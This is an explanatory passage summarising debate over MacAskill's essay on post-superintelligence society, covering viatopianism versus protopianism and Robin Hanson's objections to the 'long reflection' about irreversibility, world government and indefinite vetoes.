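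In a discussion of MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for*, one reader wanted an example in which viatopianism and protopianism would recommend different actions. MacAskill seems to intend the choice of how fast to develop AI as such an example. But a protopian who counted catastrophe among the most urgent problems might also slow AI development.

The same reader suggested that well-regulated markets might be a viatopia. Another objected that even perfectly working markets could leave billions in poverty, and that avoiding this would depend largely on redistribution. So people who disagree about the ideal society may also disagree about the intermediate one. A reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter called the hope of useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself".

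The economist Robin Hanson makes a more serious criticism of one version of viatopia, the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted. In a long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what the best society would be. According to *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson argues that ordinary small choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government. He also argues that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and that if a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might go on forever.

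EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes a further objection, that making humanity safe would already require irreversible decisions, on matters such as space colonisation and global governance, that people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. One defender replied to Hanson that a long reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, and rule out only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that if a change counts as reversible no matter how much it would take to reverse it, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible.

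MacAskill says a viatopia need not be a long reflection. But he also wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so part of Hanson's worry still applies. People who grow up under these institutions might approve of them only because they have known nothing else. A novelist could explore this by writing about a viatopia whose citizens discover that one of its founding values was wrong, and working out what they would have to do to change it.
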